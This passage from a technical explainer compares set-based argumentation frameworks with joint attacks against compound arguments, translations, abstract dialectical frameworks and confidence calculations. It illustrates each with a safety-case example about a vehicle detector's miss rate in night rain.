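Flouris and Bikakis extended these comparisons to other kinds of extension and to labellings. As in ordinary graphs, each complete labelling corresponds to exactly one complete extension, so a reviewer can use either without losing information.

### What behaves differently

Researchers also compare kinds of labelling by the general principles they satisfy. In *Rediscovering Argumentation Principles Utilizing Collective Attacks*, Dvořák, König and colleagues (2022) checked thirteen such principles for SETAFs. The grounded extension satisfies all of them except the requirement that no larger conflict-free set exist, which it also fails in ordinary graphs. Several of the principles concern evaluating a framework in parts. The old definitions gave wrong answers for these, so Dvořák and colleagues corrected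 them.

One such principle is directionality. In an ordinary graph, if no outside argument attacks a part, labelling that part alone gives the same result as labelling the whole graph. In the rain example, the part {A, C} can't be labelled separately because the label of C depends on B, even though B is the only outside argument and alone attacks neither A nor C.

Neither of the two obvious ways to cut B out of the attack ({A, B}, C) is reliable. Dropping the attack makes C in, which is wrong if B is in. Trimming it to ({A}, C) makes C out, which is wrong if E has defeated B. Dvořák and colleagues conclude that a part should be tested by whether outside arguments influence it. They split each joint attack into single arrows, here from A to C and from B to C, and call a part uninfluenced if no path of arrows leads into it from outside. The part {A, C} fails this test because B is outside it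 and has an arrow to C. So if a large safety case is divided among several teams, a team cannot sign off its module on the grounds that no single fact from another module defeats anything in it, since such a fact may still take part in a joint attack.

Joint attacks also affect how a reviewer can simplify a graph after settling some of its arguments. In an ordinary graph, the reviewer can delete every settled argument together with its arrows. In a SETAF, the correct step depends on how the argument was settled. If A is out, the reviewer deletes the whole attack ({A, B}, C), but if A is in, the attack shrinks to ({B}, C), because it now depends only on B. Removing A from the rain example made C in because A was false, so the joint attack was removed too. If a tool deletes the joint attack along with A when the reviewer has accepted A, it removes an objection that accepting A made more serious.

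The third difference arises when A is undecided and a tool moves on to B and C. The tool cannot drop the attack, because A may turn out to be true, and it cannot treat ({B}, C) as an ordinary attack, because A may turn out to be false. Dvořák and colleagues call such an attack mitigated. A mitigated attack can keep C from being in but cannot make C out, which matches the table's result when A is undecided and B is in. It also cannot defend an argument that C attacks, because a defence must defeat the attacker for certain.

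Caminada and colleagues asked whether it matters if one labels the arguments or the attacks. Their rule for attacks is similar to the one for arguments. An attack is in when every attack on any member of its attacking set is out, and it is out when at least one attack on a member of that set is in. When E attacks B, the attack ({E}, B) is in because nothing attacks E, so ({A, B}, C) is out. For complete, grounded, preferred and stable labellings, the argument labellings and attack labellings correspond one to one. Caminada and colleagues use this correspondence to translate a SETAF into an ordinary graph.

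The methods give different results for semi-stable labellings, which are the complete labellings that leave as little as possible undecided. One example has four arguments and only single attacks. Argument p attacks itself and r. Arguments q and s attack each other, and s also attacks r. If q is in, then s is out, and p and r are undecided. If s is in, then q and r are out, and only p is undecided. The second labelling is better when judged by arguments, but the two tie when judged by attacks, because in both cases the only undecided attacks are the two from p. The label of r makes no difference here, since r attacks nothing.

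This happens in an ordinary graph, so joint attacks do not cause it. It could still affect a safety case, because the top claim, like r, usually attacks nothing. Anyone who wants semi-stable labels for a safety case should label the arguments. The problem does not arise with grounded labels.

### Which combinations a SETAF can represent

To represent the joint-only defeaters of a claim, a reviewer lists the smallest sets that defeat it and enters each one as an attack. For the fault-tolerant system that stops only when all three faults occur, one attack by three arguments is enough. If any two of the faults would stop it, the reviewer needs three attacks, each by a pair. The method also handles redundant support, such as the two separate lines of evidence with three possible faults each. Their nine joint-only pairs become nine attacks on the claim, and neither line needs its own node.

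Joint attacks can represent defeaters directly whenever an additional defeater can never help the claim. Prakken's runner does not meet this condition, because he stays at home when it is only hot or only rainy but goes running when it is both. In a SETAF, any set that contains an attacker of the plan to run also attacks the plan, so the plan could not be accepted when it is both hot and rainy. Representing the runner would take extra arguments between the weather and the plan.

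The list of attacks can also become long. Suppose a claim has ten possible defeaters, and any five of them together defeat it but no four do. There are then 252 attacks, none of them redundant. Bikakis and colleagues point out that the number of attacks can grow exponentially with the number of arguments. Given the list, computing the grounded labelling takes time proportional to the list's size.

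A reviewer may not have to write out every attack. Caminada and colleagues show that assumption-based argumentation, an older system in which conclusions rest on stated assumptions, has the structure of a SETAF. Its users write rules, and a set of assumptions attacks another assumption when the rules lead from the set to the contrary of that assumption. In the rain example, one rule could be that if there are no images of night rain, the detector is untested in night rain. Another could be that if the detector is untested in night rain and the vehicle will drive in it, the measured miss rate does not carry over. The attack ({A, B}, C) follows only from the two rules together.

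A person still has to specify the joint attacks in a SETAF. Once a reviewer has recognised that the gap in the images and the vehicle's timetable matter together, a SETAF represents the combination correctly and gives C the right label as the facts about A and B change. If nobody recognises this, the graph contains no attack on C, and C is labelled in.

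## Rewriting joint attacks as single attacks

Dung's theory does not limit what an argument can contain, so a reviewer could replace the joint attack with one longer argument, "the test set has no images of rain at night, and the vehicle will drive in rain at night", with an ordinary arrow to C. On this view, SETAFs are only a convenience. Bikakis and colleagues agree that an ordinary graph can always represent a SETAF, though it may need many more arguments. The difficulty is keeping the longer argument consistent with its parts.

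### Compound arguments

If nobody challenges A or B, the compound argument AB has no attackers, so it is in and C is out, which is correct. Adding E (the operating conditions exclude rain), which attacks B, puts B out. Nothing attacks A, E or AB, so all three are in, and AB keeps C out. AB, the claim that the test set has no images of night rain and the vehicle will drive in night rain, is therefore accepted, while B, the second half of that claim, is rejected. C also stays out, although E has answered the objection.

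Nielsen and Parsons point out this problem with the coffee table example. The argument "Joe does not like Jack and there is a nail in Jack's coffee table" could remain valid after someone refuted "Joe does not like Jack", which they call nonsense.

In the rain example, the graph wrongly rejects a claim, which is at least a cautious mistake. A compound reply can make the graph wrongly accept one. Suppose someone objects that the test log comes from an older version, and an engineer replies with a compound of two facts, that the log came from build 412 and that the vehicle runs build 412. Someone then shows that the vehicle received build 413 last week, but draws an arrow only to the second fact. The compound is still in, so the objection is still out, and the graph accepts a safety claim that has lost its support.

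The remedy is for every argument that attacks A or B to attack AB too. AB is then in if and only if all attackers of A and B are out, which is when A and B are both in. It is out if and only if some attacker of A or B is in, which is when A or B is out. C therefore gets the same label as in the SETAF.

Compounds can work, but every attack on a fact must be repeated against each compound that contains it. Polberg (2016), in *Understanding the Abstract Dialectical Framework*, gives the example of a prosecutor who needs means, motive, opportunity and evidence to prove guilt. If these form one compound, an alibi has to attack both "the defendant had the opportunity" and the compound. If a fact belongs to ten compounds, each attack on it needs eleven arrows. If the reviewer forgets one, the labelling rules will not reveal the error, because they do not depend on what an argument contains.

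Nielsen and Parsons object to the remedy because it "muddles" the distinction between arguments and attacks. In Dung's graph, the arrows are the only information about how arguments interact. With compounds, the content of the arguments also restricts which arrows the reviewer may draw.

They also considered putting the connection into an underlying logic, with a rule such as "if A and B, then not C". They rejected this partly because it adds another layer of dependencies, which makes it hard to see how one set of arguments affects another. The rule would also be false in the rain example, where A and B undercut the support for C but do not rebut C.

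### Two translations that preserve the labels

A program can add the extra arguments and arrows automatically. Flouris and Bikakis turn every non-empty set of the original arguments into one argument in an ordinary graph. The rain example with E has four arguments, so its translation has 2⁴ − 1 = 15. The graph has an arrow from set S to set T whenever S attacks some member of T in the SETAF.

Every set that contains E therefore attacks every set that contains B, and every set that contains both A and B attacks every set that contains C. This gives 88 arrows in place of two attacks. The grounded labelling takes two rounds:

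1. Nothing attacks {A}, {E} or {A, E}, so these are in. The last two attack all eight sets that contain B, so those are out.
2. The only attackers of {C}, {A, C}, {C, E} and {A, C, E} contain B and are out, so these four sets are in.

The seven accepted sets are exactly the non-empty subsets of {A, C, E}, the grounded extension of the SETAF. Bikakis and colleagues report the same correspondence for complete, preferred, stable and ideal extensions. The correspondence does not always hold for conflict-free sets. The sets {A}, {B} and {C} do not attack one another, so the translated graph allows all three together even though the SETAF does not allow A, B and C together.

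The size makes this translation impractical. Twenty arguments become 1,048,575, however few attacks there are.

Bikakis and colleagues also describe a much smaller translation by Sylwia Polberg, who compared translations between many kinds of framework in *Intertranslatability of Abstract Argumentation Frameworks* (2017). Each argument x gets a twin x′, which stands for "x is rejected", and each attack becomes an argument too. The arrows follow three rules:

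- Each argument attacks its own twin.
- The twin of each member of an attacking set attacks the argument that represents that attack.
- The argument that represents an attack attacks the original target.

In the rain example, let r₁ represent the attack by A and B on C, and r₂ the attack by E on B. The translation has ten arguments: four originals, four twins, r₁ and r₂. It has nine arrows. The grounded labelling now proceeds as follows:

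| Round | Newly in | Newly out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, E | A′, E′ |
| 2 | r₂ | B |
| 3 | B′ | r₁ |
| 4 | C | C′ |

In round 2, r₂ is in because its only attacker, E′, is out. In round 3, B′ is in because B is out, and B′ then defeats r₁, the joint attack. C has no other attacker, so it is in. Without E and r₂, A and B would both be in and their twins out, so r₁ would be in and C out.

The translation works for any SETAF. A twin is undecided when its argument is undecided, and otherwise has the opposite label. An attack is therefore in exactly when every member of the attacking set is in, and out exactly when some member is out. Its target is in when all the attacks on it are out, and out when one of them is in. These conditions reproduce the SETAF labelling rule, so the complete labellings match one to one.

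The translation turns n arguments and m attacks into 2n + m arguments, so 20 arguments with 100 attacks become 140 arguments. A program can instead leave ordinary attacks as arrows and use twins only for the members of joint attacks. This reduces the rain example to seven arguments: A, B, C, E, A′, B′ and r₁.

### Expressiveness

Both translations add arguments. In *On the expressive power of collective attacks*, Dvořák, Fandinno and Woltran (2019) used signatures to study what ordinary graphs can do without added arguments. For a given kind of extension, the signature of a type of framework is the collection of every set of extensions that a framework of that type can produce. If SETAFs can produce a set of extensions that ordinary graphs cannot, the signature of SETAFs is larger.

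Their example has three arguments, a, b and c, and its stable extensions are {a, b}, {a, c} and {b, c}. A stable extension is a conflict-free set of arguments that attacks every argument outside it. Suppose that the detector's computer can process full-resolution images (a), run at 30 frames a second (b) and stay within its power limit (c), but can do only two of these at once. The three extensions are then the three workable designs.

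A SETAF produces this result if each pair of arguments attacks the third. The pair {a, b} is stable because it attacks c and is conflict-free, since every attack on a or b requires c. The same reasoning applies to the other two pairs. No other set is stable, because the set of all three arguments attacks itself, and a single argument or the empty set attacks nothing.

No ordinary graph with only these three arguments has all the required extensions. For {a, b} to be stable, either a or b must attack c. If a attacks c, then {a, c} is not conflict-free and so cannot be an extension, and if b attacks c, the same is true of {b, c}.

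Dvořák, Fandinno and Woltran prove that a SETAF can have any finite collection of sets as its stable extensions, provided that no set in the collection contains another. If at least one of the sets is non-empty, it is enough for each set to attack every argument outside it. In an ordinary graph, each extension S must also contain, for every argument x outside it, some argument that never appears in an extension with x. The example fails this condition because c appears with a in one extension and with b in another.

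The permitted size of an attacking set also affects which results are possible. Suppose a framework has four arguments, a, b, c and d, and its stable extensions are the four sets of three. The set {a, b, c} must then attack d, but an attack by only a and b, for example, would rule out {a, b, d}, so a, b and c must attack d together. Dvořák, Fandinno and Woltran show that raising the size limit by one always makes new results possible. A review tool that allows only pairs of attackers would therefore need extra arguments to represent some larger combinations.

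*Characterizing Realizability in Abstract Argumentation* (Linsbichler, Pührer and Strass, 2016) gives a similar ordering for results with three truth values. It uses the same three attacks to separate SETAFs from ordinary graphs.

These results are consistent with the translations because the translations add arguments. The twin translation turns the three-argument example into a graph with nine arguments, whose stable extensions are {a, b}, {a, c} and {b, c} if the reader ignores the twins and the arguments that represent attacks. Dvořák, Keshavarzi Zafarghandi and Woltran (2020), in *Expressiveness of SETAFs and Support-Free ADFs under 3-valued Semantics*, note that SETAFs and ordinary graphs are equally expressive if such extra arguments are allowed. The sceptic is therefore right that joint attacks do not make new calculations possible, but they do allow a graph whose only nodes are the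 statements under review.

The signature result also does not apply to grounded extensions, which are the most useful kind for a safety case. Dvořák, Fandinno and Woltran show that ordinary graphs and SETAFs have the same signature for grounded extensions. This is because each framework has one grounded extension, and any set of arguments is the grounded extension of a graph that contains just those arguments and no attacks.

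This equality covers only one finished review at a time, but a reviewer needs a graph that stays correct as people add replies to A and B. If A and B are both in, C must be out, so an ordinary graph over these statements needs an arrow to C from A or from B. That arrow keeps C out even after a reply has defeated the other premise. The argument about a, b and c therefore also applies to the grounded labelling once people can add replies.

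### Complexity and solvers

Joint attacks do not move the standard problems into a harder complexity class. The grounded labelling can still be computed quickly. Bikakis and colleagues report that deciding whether some stable extension contains a given argument is NP-complete, as in ordinary graphs. A computer can quickly check a proposed extension, but nobody knows a polynomial-time method for finding one in every case. Deciding whether every preferred extension contains the argument is probably harder.

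The comparison depends on how one measures size. Complexity results for ordinary graphs often count only arguments, because n arguments can have at most n² attacks. A SETAF can have far more attacks, so its size has to include both arguments and attacks. Dvořák, König and Woltran, in *Treewidth for Argumentation Frameworks with Collective Attacks*, likewise describe SETAFs as more compact than ordinary graphs but no easier to solve in the worst case.

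Translation can slow a solver down. Bikakis and colleagues give a search algorithm for preferred labellings whose running time grows exponentially with the number of arguments but only polynomially with the number of attacks. If a program turns attacks into arguments, the running time grows exponentially with the number of attacks too. A SETAF with 20 arguments and 100 attacks has about a million sets of arguments to consider, while its twin translation has more than 10⁴². A good solver would avoid most of this extra search, since the labels of the original arguments determine all the others. For the grounded labelling, the twin translation adds little work.

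Only the subset translation increases the number of arguments exponentially. The twin translation grows in proportion to the number of arguments and attacks. Bikakis and colleagues' description of the translations shows this difference, but they later warn of an exponential increase when discussing both as ways to use existing solvers.

Reviewers do not need to translate, because ASPARTIX accepts SETAFs directly. Its input gives each attack an identifier, names the target and lists the members separately, so the rain objection becomes one attack with two membership entries. Bikakis and colleagues also mention joukko, which uses a propositional logic solver and had just been released in a first version when they wrote in 2021. They add that systems for abstract dialectical frameworks, such as k++ADF, YADF and DIAMOND, can evaluate SETAFs without extra arguments.

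### Abstract dialectical frameworks

Gerhard Brewka and Stefan Woltran introduced abstract dialectical frameworks (ADFs) in 2010. Each node in an ADF has an acceptance condition, a logical formula that determines the node's status from the status of the nodes linked to it. The rain example needs four conditions:

- A: always true
- E: always true
- B: not E
- C: not A or not B

To compute the grounded result, a solver starts with every node undecided. It makes a node true if its condition holds for every possible assignment of values to the undecided nodes, and false if its condition fails for every one. Here A and E become true first, then B becomes false, then C becomes true.

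Any SETAF converts to an ADF in the same way. For each attack on a node, the node's condition requires at least one of the attack's members to be false. Dvořák, Keshavarzi Zafarghandi and Woltran prove that the SETAF and the ADF then have exactly the same labellings, over the same nodes. They also find that an ADF whose links are all attacks can do only one thing that a SETAF cannot, which is to make a node false from the start, with no accepted attacker.

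ADFs with other kinds of link can express more. Prakken's runner goes out when it is both hot and raining, but not when it is only one of the two, and the single condition "heat if and only if rain" captures this. A single condition can also state a threshold such as "fewer than five of these ten defeaters hold", which would require 252 joint attacks.

Even where joint attacks are enough, a formula may be shorter. A SETAF lists the ways a claim can fail. *On the Equivalence Between Abstract Dialectical Frameworks and Logic Programs* (Alcântara, Sá and Acosta-Guadarrama, 2019) shows how to write the condition for a node with only attacking links as a list of the ways it can survive. For the two separate lines of evidence with three possible faults each, the SETAF needs nine joint attacks, while the survival condition has two alternatives: either the first line has no faults or the second has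 none.

This flexibility has drawbacks. An ADF can contain two claims that are each acceptable exactly when the other is. The grounded result leaves both undecided, but another assignment that satisfies both conditions makes both true without outside evidence. Stable models exclude such circular support, so the choice of evaluation method matters more than in the rain example. General formulas also make some problems harder to compute, though Bikakis and colleagues expect the extra computation to be modest for conditions that come from SETAFs. Polberg acknowledges that the unusual structure of ADFs can deter people from using them.

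### Readability and traceability

The representations differ most when someone has to read the graph or add to it. For each representation, the table gives the size of the rain example with E included and what is needed to add one new reply to A.

| Representation | Size | New reply to A |
|---|---|---|
| Compound argument | 5 arguments, 3 arrows | 1 argument, an arrow to A and an arrow to each compound that contains A |
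| Subset translation | 15 arguments, 88 arrows | 16 arguments and all their arrows |
| Twin translation | 10 arguments, 9 arrows | 3 arguments, 3 arrows |
| SETAF | 4 arguments, 2 attacks | 1 argument, 1 attack |
| ADF | 4 nodes, 3 links | 1 node, 1 link and a new condition for A |

A compound is the easiest to read at first, because the whole objection is in one sentence. But it is a poor record of who can answer which part, since the team that collected the images can dispute only half of it. The subset translation is useful for proofs, but reviewers should not have to read it.

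When C is in, the twin translation lets a reader trace the labels back through r₁ and B′ to E and see where the joint attack failed. However, six of the ten nodes describe the state of the review, and only four describe the vehicle. An engineer who came across B′ in a diagram might reasonably look for evidence to support it, even though its label depends only on B.

Because each attack has its own node, a reviewer can also challenge the attack without denying its premises. Suppose an independent laboratory finds that night rain does not change this camera's miss rate. The finding attacks r₁ but not A or B. In a SETAF, the reviewer has to add a third member to the joint attack, "night rain changes the miss rate", which the finding can then attack. The logician Dov Gabbay represented attacks on attacks in a similar way. As Bikakis and colleagues explain, he treated an attack from one argument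 on another as a second attacker that has to join the first argument.

In a SETAF, each objection is a separate item, so a tool can store its author, date and reply with it. An ADF combines all the objections to a claim into one formula. Two reviewers who find unrelated problems with C would both have to edit that formula, and a later reader would need its edit history to see who added what. ADFs are worth this trouble when a claim has a threshold or when defeaters cancel each other out. For an objection like the one about night rain, reviewers should work with the SETAF and leave any translation to the software.

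## What an attack graph does not record

In a SETAF, B gets the same label whether the operator has confirmed that the vehicle will drive in rain at night or a reviewer suspects it. The graph also leaves out the evidence for C and how large each doubt is. Researchers have found ways to add this information, but each has drawbacks, and some interfere with the labelling rules.

### Doubts that nobody has examined

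As *Notes on Abstract Argumentation Theory* (2018) explains, unattacked arguments always win because the graph contains no counter-argument to them. An opponent's silence in a debate is a fair sign that the opponent has no answer, but in a safety review it may only mean that nobody has asked the operator yet. Bloomfield and Rushby want developers to raise doubts deliberately to guard against confirmation bias, and accept that a doubt may start as little more than a feeling that something is wrong. If every such feeling counted as established, one vague entry could defeat any claim in the safety case.

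A reviewer can prevent this by making an unexamined doubt attack itself. Suppose the graph contains the attack ({B}, B). B cannot be in, because it would then have an accepted attacker. It cannot be out either, because its only attacker is B, which would not be accepted. B is therefore undecided in every complete labelling, and if A is in, C is undecided too. If the operator later confirms B, the reviewer deletes the self-attack, and C goes out. If E refutes B instead, B is out and C is in, and the self-attack can stay because it no longer has any effect.

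*Splitting Argumentation Frameworks with Collective Attacks and Supports* (Berthold, Blümel and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for labelling a SETAF in two parts. When the first part leaves a member of a joint attack undecided, the method replaces that member with the attack's target. For example, if A is undecided, ({A, B}, C) becomes ({B, C}, C), which can stop C from being labelled in but cannot make it out. A reviewer could use the same device when A and B are both established but nobody has examined whether they matter together. The attack ({A, B, C}, C) would leave C undecided until someone does.

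The main side effect is on stable extensions, which have to attack every argument they leave out. No stable extension can contain a self-attacking doubt, so each one has to attack it. If no other argument attacks the doubt, the graph has no stable extension, even if the doubt has nothing to do with the rest of the safety case. Caminada, Carnielli and Dunne, in *Semi-Stable Semantics*, compare this failure to an operating system in which one misbehaving program brings down all the others. The failure can also be dangerous, because a tool that checks whether C belongs to every stable extension will report that it does, simply because no stable extension lacks C, and will report the same for every other claim.

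A self-attack can also remove some stable extensions and leave others. With the two conflicting versions of the operating conditions, E (which excludes rain) and G (which permits it), both preferred labellings are stable if no argument attacks itself: one accepts E and C, and the other accepts G and B. Suppose the reviewer then makes B attack itself, because nobody has asked whether the operator will send the vehicle out on wet nights. The labelling that accepts G now leaves B undecided, so it is no longer stable. Only the labelling that accepts E and C remains, so by recording a doubt about B the reviewer has settled which version is in force, in favour of the claim.

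Semi-stable labellings do not solve this problem. Every finite graph has one, but when a graph has stable labellings, as this one does, its semi-stable labellings are the same as its stable ones. The grounded labelling correctly leaves E, G, B and C undecided, so anyone who uses self-attacks to mark doubts should use it.

Some newer evaluation rules ignore self-attacking arguments. Bodanza (2025), in *Cogent argument extensions are weakly admissible but not vice versa*, gives an example with two arguments, *a* and *b*, where *a* attacks both itself and *b*. Dung's rules do not allow *b* to be accepted. Bodanza thinks it should be, since its only attacker is irrational, and discusses two rules that allow this, cogency and weak admissibility. *On Strong and Weak Admissibility in Non-Flat Assumption-Based Argumentation* (2025) notes that under weak admissibility self-attackers make no difference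 in SETAFs either. Andrews, San Mauro and Spoerl (2026), in *Tenability and Weak Semantics*, propose a game in which a speaker must answer every consistent line of attack, and no such line can include a self-attacker.

These rules make sense for an argument that actually undermines itself. But the statement that the vehicle will drive in rain at night is not irrational, and its self-attack is only a marker. A tool that followed any of these rules could accept C because it would ignore the unexamined doubt. Andrews and colleagues also describe a family of rules that can accept an argument while some of its attackers are undecided. That might suit a criminal trial, where the accused gets the benefit of the doubt, but in a safety review the burden of proof is on the developer.

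Another option is to mark the doubt as uncertain. *A Note on Rich Incomplete Argumentation Frameworks* (2020) describes graphs that list definite arguments and attacks separately from possible ones. Each way of settling the possible items gives an ordinary graph, called a completion. If we extend these graphs to joint attacks, the rain example with B uncertain has two completions, one with B, where C is out, and one without B, where C is in. Nothing attacks itself, so marking a doubt this way does not destroy stable extensions. The disadvantage is the number of completions, which reaches 1,048,576 with twenty independent doubts.

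Under a complete labelling, a reader must accept every argument that nothing attacks. Müller, Vesic and Yun (2026) drop this requirement in *Rejecting Arguments Based on Doubt in Structured Bipolar Argumentation*. They think a rational person may reject such an argument because of a doubt, even without a counter-argument. In their example, someone argues that a violin is a Stradivarius because Alex says so. A listener who suspects that Alex knows nothing about violins can withhold belief until someone supports what Alex said.

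In the same way, a reviewer who doubts B could accept A and suspend judgement on B. The reviewer could not yet accept C, because C needs a defence against A and B, and doubting B does not count as an attack on B. This gives the same result as the self-attack without adding an artificial arrow to the graph. A second reviewer may accept both A and B, and a third may accept neither, and all three positions are reasonable by this standard. The approach describes what each reader may believe, so a team that needs one shared result still has to record which doubts are open. Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 does this by treating the target of any uninvestigated defeater as unsupported.

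### Support and the target of an attack

A complete labelling also accepts claims that have no evidence. If someone adds "the detector works in snow" to the graph without giving a reason, the claim is labelled "in" until somebody attacks it.

An arrow also doesn't show which part of an argument it attacks. Suppose one node contains the top claim, that the detector meets its 7% target on the road, and the whole argument for it, including the result of the test on the verification images. Failed road trials, an outdated test log and the rain objection then all appear as arrows to that node. Each causes the node to be labelled "out", although only the road trials show that the top claim is false.

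The simplest fix is to give the inference its own node. The rain example already has such a node in C, the statement that the miss rate measured in testing holds on the road. T and C together imply D. With all three as separate nodes, an attack on T undermines the evidence, an attack on C undercuts the inference, and an attack on D rebuts the claim. The joint undercut is still ({A, B}, C). This approach adds a node for every inference step but requires no new theory.

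The graph still needs to show that D depends on T and C. Otherwise D has no attackers and stays in after A and B have put C out. Bikakis and colleagues translate one kind of support into attacks, and their method extends to two supporters. Add a node N, "D lacks support", which attacks D, and let T and C jointly attack N. Now if C is out, N is in and D is out. That is too harsh, because a claim that has lost its support may still be true. If N also attacks itself, the grounded labelling gives better results:

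| Situation | C | N | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B are in | out | undecided | undecided |
| E puts B out | in | out | in |
| E puts B out, and the road trials attack D | in | out | out |

D is now undecided after an undercut and out after a rebuttal. This requires another node for each supported claim, and the self-attack causes the same problem with stable extensions as before. The last row is also contradictory, because T and C are both in and together imply D, but D is out.

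Bipolar frameworks, which have an explicit support relation as well as attacks, can detect such contradictions. Berthold and colleagues study a version in which sets of arguments can attack or support jointly. If an acceptable set contains every member of a supporting set, it must also contain the argument they support. Suppose T and C jointly support D, and F, the report of the road trials, attacks D. Nothing attacks T, C or F, so every complete extension must contain all three. It must then also contain D, but F attacks D. There is therefore no complete extension, and no grounded one either. Berthold and colleagues give a larger example with the same result. The contradiction is real, but a tool that reports it by returning no labelling gives little help in assessing the other two hundred claims.

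Cramer and Friese (2026), in *Satisfying Rationality Postulates of Structured Argumentation Through Deductive Support*, trace the contradiction back to its source. If the road trials put D out and T is accepted, their rules reject C unless C is stronger than T. This is the right conclusion, because if the log is accurate and the detector still fails on the road, the measured rate does not carry over. They also prove that their framework always has exactly one grounded labelling. But the framework requires someone to rank the arguments by strength, and it allows only single arguments to attack.

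In both frameworks, a reader who accepts the supporters must accept the claim, but losing a supporter does not count against the claim. If A and B put C out and nothing attacks D, D can still be in. A safety case therefore needs N, or something like it, even in a framework with supports.

Structured argumentation goes further by building each argument from premises and rules. *Expressivity Results for Structured Argumentation Frameworks with Uncertain Rules and Premises* (2025) describes one such system, ASPIC+, in which every attack undermines, rebuts or undercuts its target. To represent the rain objection, an engineer would enter T as a premise and write two rules:

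1. If T, then normally D.
2. If A and B, then rule 1 does not apply.

From A, B and the second rule, the program builds an argument that undercuts the first rule. If an argument based on E then defeats B, it also defeats the undercut, because the undercut uses B as a premise. The program adds this attack automatically, whereas with compound arguments someone had to remember to draw it. A claim without evidence gets no argument unless someone enters it as a premise or writes a rule that needs no evidence. Some versions allow uncertain premises or rules, so a reviewer could attach an unexamined doubt to the specific premise or rule it concerns.

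Writing the rules takes work because safety cases are mostly in ordinary language, and Bloomfield and Rushby deliberately avoid interpreting that language formally when they assess whether an argument is valid. Müller and colleagues need less preparation because they take arguments as people give them. They assign each argument a name, which expresses the claim that its conclusion follows from its premises, and an undercut attacks that name. A team with an existing safety case can get most of the benefit by adding a separate node for each disputed inference as objections arrive.

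### Reasons that add up

An attack in a SETAF either succeeds or fails, and ten successful attacks on a claim have no more effect than one. Reviewers, however, often have a long list of small doubts, none of which would worry them much alone. The adding up of separately weak reasons into one strong reason is called accrual. As Bikakis and colleagues report, Prakken proposed three principles for it:

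- A combination of reasons is sometimes weaker than the reasons in it, because they may not be independent. The runner's view of heat and rain is an example.
- Once a combination applies, its parts no longer apply separately. Someone who has weighed heat and rain together should not then count the heat again.
- A flawed reason adds nothing.

Not everyone accepts the first principle. Some theories, called graded semantics, calculate an argument's strength from the combined strength of its attackers and supporters. Bikakis and colleagues note that in general these theories make an argument weaker whenever it gains attackers, so they cannot represent Prakken's runner. Prakken seems right about reasons in general. For example, a second report of a fault may come from the same broken instrument as the first, in which case it should add little or nothing.

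Researchers also disagree about whether Dung's theory can accommodate accrual. *On the Graded Acceptability of Arguments in Abstract and Instantiated Argumentation* (2018) cites earlier work that argued it cannot, and partly disputes this by showing that a simple form of accrual, based on counting, fits the theory. Counting is enough only when all the doubts are the same size, because it gives a trivial doubt the same weight as a large one.

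Prakken distinguished two ways to formalise accrual. One is to write a separate rule for each combination of reasons, and the other is to collect the reasons and then combine them. Joint attacks follow the first approach. Suppose an organisation will accept a total doubt of at most 5% about D, where the doubt about a claim is the probability that it is false. The doubts about T and C are 3% each, so either alone is within the limit, but together they come to 6%. A single joint attack by the two doubts represents this correctly, and the pair passes the subset test, although either doubt would be enough on its own if it were larger.

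Suppose the argument for D needs twenty items, with a 1% doubt about each. Five doubts add up to exactly 5%, which is allowed, and six exceed the limit. Every set of six is therefore a minimal joint attack, and there are 20! / (6! × 14!) = 38,760 of them. If a reviewer raises one estimate from 1% to 2%, the sets of six that include that doubt are no longer minimal, because that doubt and any four others now exceed the limit. Someone then has to delete 11,628 attacks and add 3,876. The labels also don't show how far the total doubt exceeds the limit, since D is out whether the total is 6% or 20%.

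Bloomfield and Rushby replace all this with a sum. Since T and C together imply D, D can be false only if at least one of them is false. The probability of this is no greater than the two doubts added together:

P(not D) ≤ P(not T) + P(not C)

Bloomfield and Rushby call this calculation the sum of doubts. It does not require T and C to be independent. Their alternative is to multiply the confidence in each item, which does assume independence. For two items with 97% confidence each, the product is 94.09%, so the doubt is 5.91%, compared with 6% for the sum. The gap widens as doubts grow. With five subclaims and one side-claim, all at 90%, the product gives 53% confidence in the parent claim and the sum of doubts gives 40%. They regard neither method as correct, but expect any reasonable estimate to lie between the two.

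Both calculations depend only on the evidence and assumptions, not on how the author arranges the argument above them. A limit of 5% shared among twenty items therefore leaves 0.25% for each. Bloomfield and Rushby work through an argument with four levels, in which every step rests on four items and confidence in each item at the bottom is 99%. The product gives about 7% confidence in the top claim, and the sum of doubts gives none. They consider these generic calculations too pessimistic, partly because they take no account of the particular system. Aircraft controls, for example, often mask or correct small faults. Bloomfield and Rushby use the numbers to find weak parts of an argument and to compare alternatives. Applying a fixed limit of 5% would rely more heavily on the numbers than these uses do.

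There is also evidence against relying on such numbers alone. Graydon and Holloway examined twelve published methods for calculating confidence in assurance arguments. They altered the examples originally given for each method and found that every method could produce implausible results. Bloomfield and Rushby suspect that these methods were meant to judge an argument's logic and the strength of its evidence at the same time. They therefore check the logic first and calculate confidence only for arguments that pass.

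The logic matters because adding doubts assumes that the claim needs every item. Either the image test or the track trials would be enough to support the 7% target. If there is a 3% doubt about each, the probability that both fail is at most 3%, and only 0.09% if the failures are independent. Adding the doubts would give 6% and wrongly put the claim over the limit. Addition also fails for the rain objection. A is certain, since the test set plainly has no images of night rain, so if B has a 2% chance of being true, the objection has a 2% chance of holding. Adding the probabilities of A and B would give a meaningless 102%.

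*Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) includes these differences in the calculation. It uses one operation for subclaims that are all needed, another for alternatives, and others for several pieces of evidence about the same claim, depending on whether the evidence is independent. The proposal is compositional, meaning that the confidence in a large argument follows from the confidence in its parts and how they are connected.

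Each element gets three numbers that add up to 1, for belief, disbelief and uncertainty. With r favourable observations and s unfavourable ones, they are usually:

- belief = r / (r + s + 2)
- disbelief = s / (r + s + 2)
- uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

A claim that nobody has examined has an uncertainty of 1. A claim with 49 observations for it and 49 against it has 0.49 belief, 0.49 disbelief and 0.02 uncertainty. With a neutral starting assumption, both claims have an expected probability of 50%, so that probability alone can't show whether a claim is unexamined or has been examined thoroughly and is still disputed.

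Herd and colleagues also justify each inference with two further opinions: how far to believe the conclusion if the premise is true, and how far if it is false. The rain objection would lower the first of these for the step from T to D and leave the opinion about T unchanged, as an undercut should. Someone still has to decide how much to lower it and notice that A matters only because of B. The proposal is new, and the simple example used to illustrate it cannot show whether the resulting confidence matches how often claims turn out to be true.

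A number works better than joint attacks when there are many doubts, reviewers can estimate them on the same scale, and it makes little difference which ones remain. It also reflects partial progress. If further checks halve one of the two 3% doubts, the total falls to 4.5%, which is within the limit, although both doubts remain. A joint attack works better when one fact matters only because of another, as with A and B, or when nobody can give a credible probability.

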